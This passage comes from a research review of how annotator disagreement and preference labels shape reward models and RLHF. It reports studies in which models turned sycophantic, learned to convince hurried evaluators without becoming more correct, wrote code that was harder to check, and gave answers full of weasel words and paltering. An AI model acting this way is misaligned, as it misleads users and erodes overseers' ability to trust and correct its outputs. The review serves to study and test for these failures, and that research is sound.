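Much of this agreement was appropriate, since a good answer to a valid claim usually agrees with it. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where users label answers to their own prompts. This figure is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. A developer could test the conjecture by having a second person label a sample of each user's comparisons.

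Preference labels may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than many researchers have assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, preference training raised sycophancy in four (by 4.2 percentage points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

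This is good evidence that preference training does not cause most sycophancy, at least in these models. But Yang and colleagues did not vary who gave the labels, so their results don't show what the models would have learned from different annotators. Developers need to measure sycophancy both before and after preference training, or they will blame the labels for habits the model already had.

### Convincing evaluators without being right

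Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same kind of problem in tasks with known answers. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked people to judge whether the results were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Correctness barely improved after training, but people approved of the results more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

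| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Chatbot Arena users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Stories | Judgements of answers to similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The reward for programs was designed to match what the evaluators could see. In a pilot, they had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

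Later checks weakened these findings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and in a longer post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that the code had cut each story to 482 tokens, or a few hundred words, which made most questions impossible to answer. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

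They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose significantly along with the reward. However, they corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy was lower, but it no longer declined as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

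Wen and colleagues replied that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that evaluators in a hurry can't read long documents either. Their experiment is still weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is better evidence of what happens when nobody who gives the reward can check the facts, since a model can then increase its reward only by sounding better. Giving annotators sources and enough time to read them is the equivalent of restoring the story.

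### Confidence, length and fluency

A slight preference in the labels can accompany a much stronger one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices between original and rewritten answers with those of reward models and AI judges. Each rewrite exaggerated either length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

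In the data used to train those reward models, annotators favoured jargon only slightly, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time when the other didn't. They chose answers with lists more often, 65.5% of the time, and the reward models' strong preference for lists mostly matched people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge only 100 pairs for each feature, and a correlation with the training labels doesn't prove that the labels caused the bias. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version lost reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

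Policy training can amplify a preference further. Nvidia told the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference to use length only to break ties, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the English labels favoured longer answers anyway. The policy trained with the English reward model wrote substantially longer answers than those the reward model was trained on. The policy trained with the multilingual reward model wrote slightly shorter answers than before. The annotators, prompts and languages all differed, so the annotators may not be the reason for the difference in length.

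Annotators' explanations may not reveal a preference for style or sycophancy. In HelpSteer2-Preference, only 5.9% of the written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned qualities related to sycophancy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but annotators couldn't have reported an influence they didn't notice.

Answers can become less honest as they win more approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

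Correcting for one feature is hard, partly because features occur together. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared chatbots' answers to medical questions. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for those they rejected. But once the analysis accounted for other features of style, length no longer predicted their choices, while bold text and lists still did. A developer who penalised length might therefore be correcting for the wrong feature.

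Penalising length can also make another bias worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the harm. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, which shows that the penalty was responsible.

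### The risks of using only experts

Experts respond to presentation as well. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers they compared. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

In a subset of 5,168 comparisons, the clinicians still rarely chose an answer that they had rated less accurate (2.1% of the time) or more harmful (4.0%). Much more often, they had given both answers the same rating for accuracy (37%) or harmlessness (42%), so something else decided the choice. Elhassan and colleagues class clarity and completeness as surface features, but an incomplete answer can be unsafe if it omits a warning. Still, a reward model trained only on these choices could learn to favour long, polished answers. Keeping the separate safety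 ratings would let the developer train on safety directly.

Expert-only data can also cover some subjects thinly. Elhassan and colleagues' data include 2,084 answers about reproductive health but only 41 about general surgery. None of the 41 had a serious problem, but with so few answers, the true rate could be as high as 7%. Across specialties with more data, the share of answers with a serious problem ranged from 0.5% in endocrinology to 38.2% in pathology, and was 89.9% for heart tracings. A reward model trained on one specialty may therefore be unreliable in another.

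A small group of experts may also teach the model one professional school's habits. Of the three psychiatrists with incompatible approaches, one wanted explicit reminders that the user was talking to an AI. If a developer had hired only that psychiatrist, the model would probably have learned to put a reminder in every answer about mental health. Labels from experts who trained elsewhere might reveal such a habit.

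Experts may also be poor judges of what other people can understand. A pharmacist might approve of advice to "monitor your INR", but many patients wouldn't know that INR measures how slowly blood clots. If a model writes for the public, the developer should ask some lay readers what they would do after reading an answer. This would show, for example, whether an accurate warning about ibuprofen would stop them from taking it.

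### Predicting the behaviour and testing for it

Few studies have trained models on the same disagreements combined in different ways. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares five ways, measuring how much each reduced the toxicity of a model's answers:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
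| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Choose one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives the model the most training examples and requiring unanimity gives it the fewest, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Averaging and majority vote should produce similar numbers of examples, so averaging's advantage over majority vote is less likely to come from the amount of data. But judgments of toxicity depend partly on values, so the methods may rank differently on questions of fact.

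*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority votes to overconfident predictions about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. It only hypothesizes that reward models have the same problem, because its evidence comes from one dataset and one type of classifier.

A developer can test for a learned error before running full policy training. The language model writes N answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 30% of the answers are confident and wrong, and the reward model always scores them above correct ones. The chosen answer will be wrong 76% of the time with N = 4 and 99.7% of the time with N = 16. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny reward gap can change which answer is chosen if the gap is consistent.

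Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a reward model only on existing comparisons can't distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. They recommend also testing the answers a policy produces when it is optimized against the reward model, starting from at least two different models, and tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it worked.

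The table lists the behaviour to expect from each way of combining labels and a test that could reveal it:

| Combination rule | Behaviour to expect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pooling or majority vote | Confident repetition of mistakes that most annotators share | On gold prompts, see whether wrong answers become more common as N rises |
| Vote shares as soft labels | The same shared mistakes, with smaller reward gaps on disputed answers | Compare the scores with gold answers from outside the crowd |
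| Reliability estimated from the labels alone | Answers that suit the largest group whose members agree | Look for experts with low reliability scores in their own field, and have a second expert check their labels |
| Extra weight for expert labels | Fewer crowd errors if the weight is high enough, and more of the experts' tastes | Train with several weights, and check both gold items and lay readers' understanding |
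| Expert labels only | Better answers in the experts' fields, unpredictable ones elsewhere, and possibly one school's habits | Test neglected subjects, and ask experts who trained elsewhere |
| Unanimous comparisons only | Sound choices in easy cases and little guidance in disputed ones | Hold out disputed comparisons that have trusted answers |
| A separate output for each pool | Expert standards only where the developer applies the expert score | Ask medical questions in everyday words, such as one about a sore back, and check which score applies |
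| User ratings as an extra reward | More agreement and flattery | Ask each question with and without the user's mistaken belief, before and after training |
| A penalty for length | Shorter answers, possibly with more confidence and less accuracy | Measure confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions |
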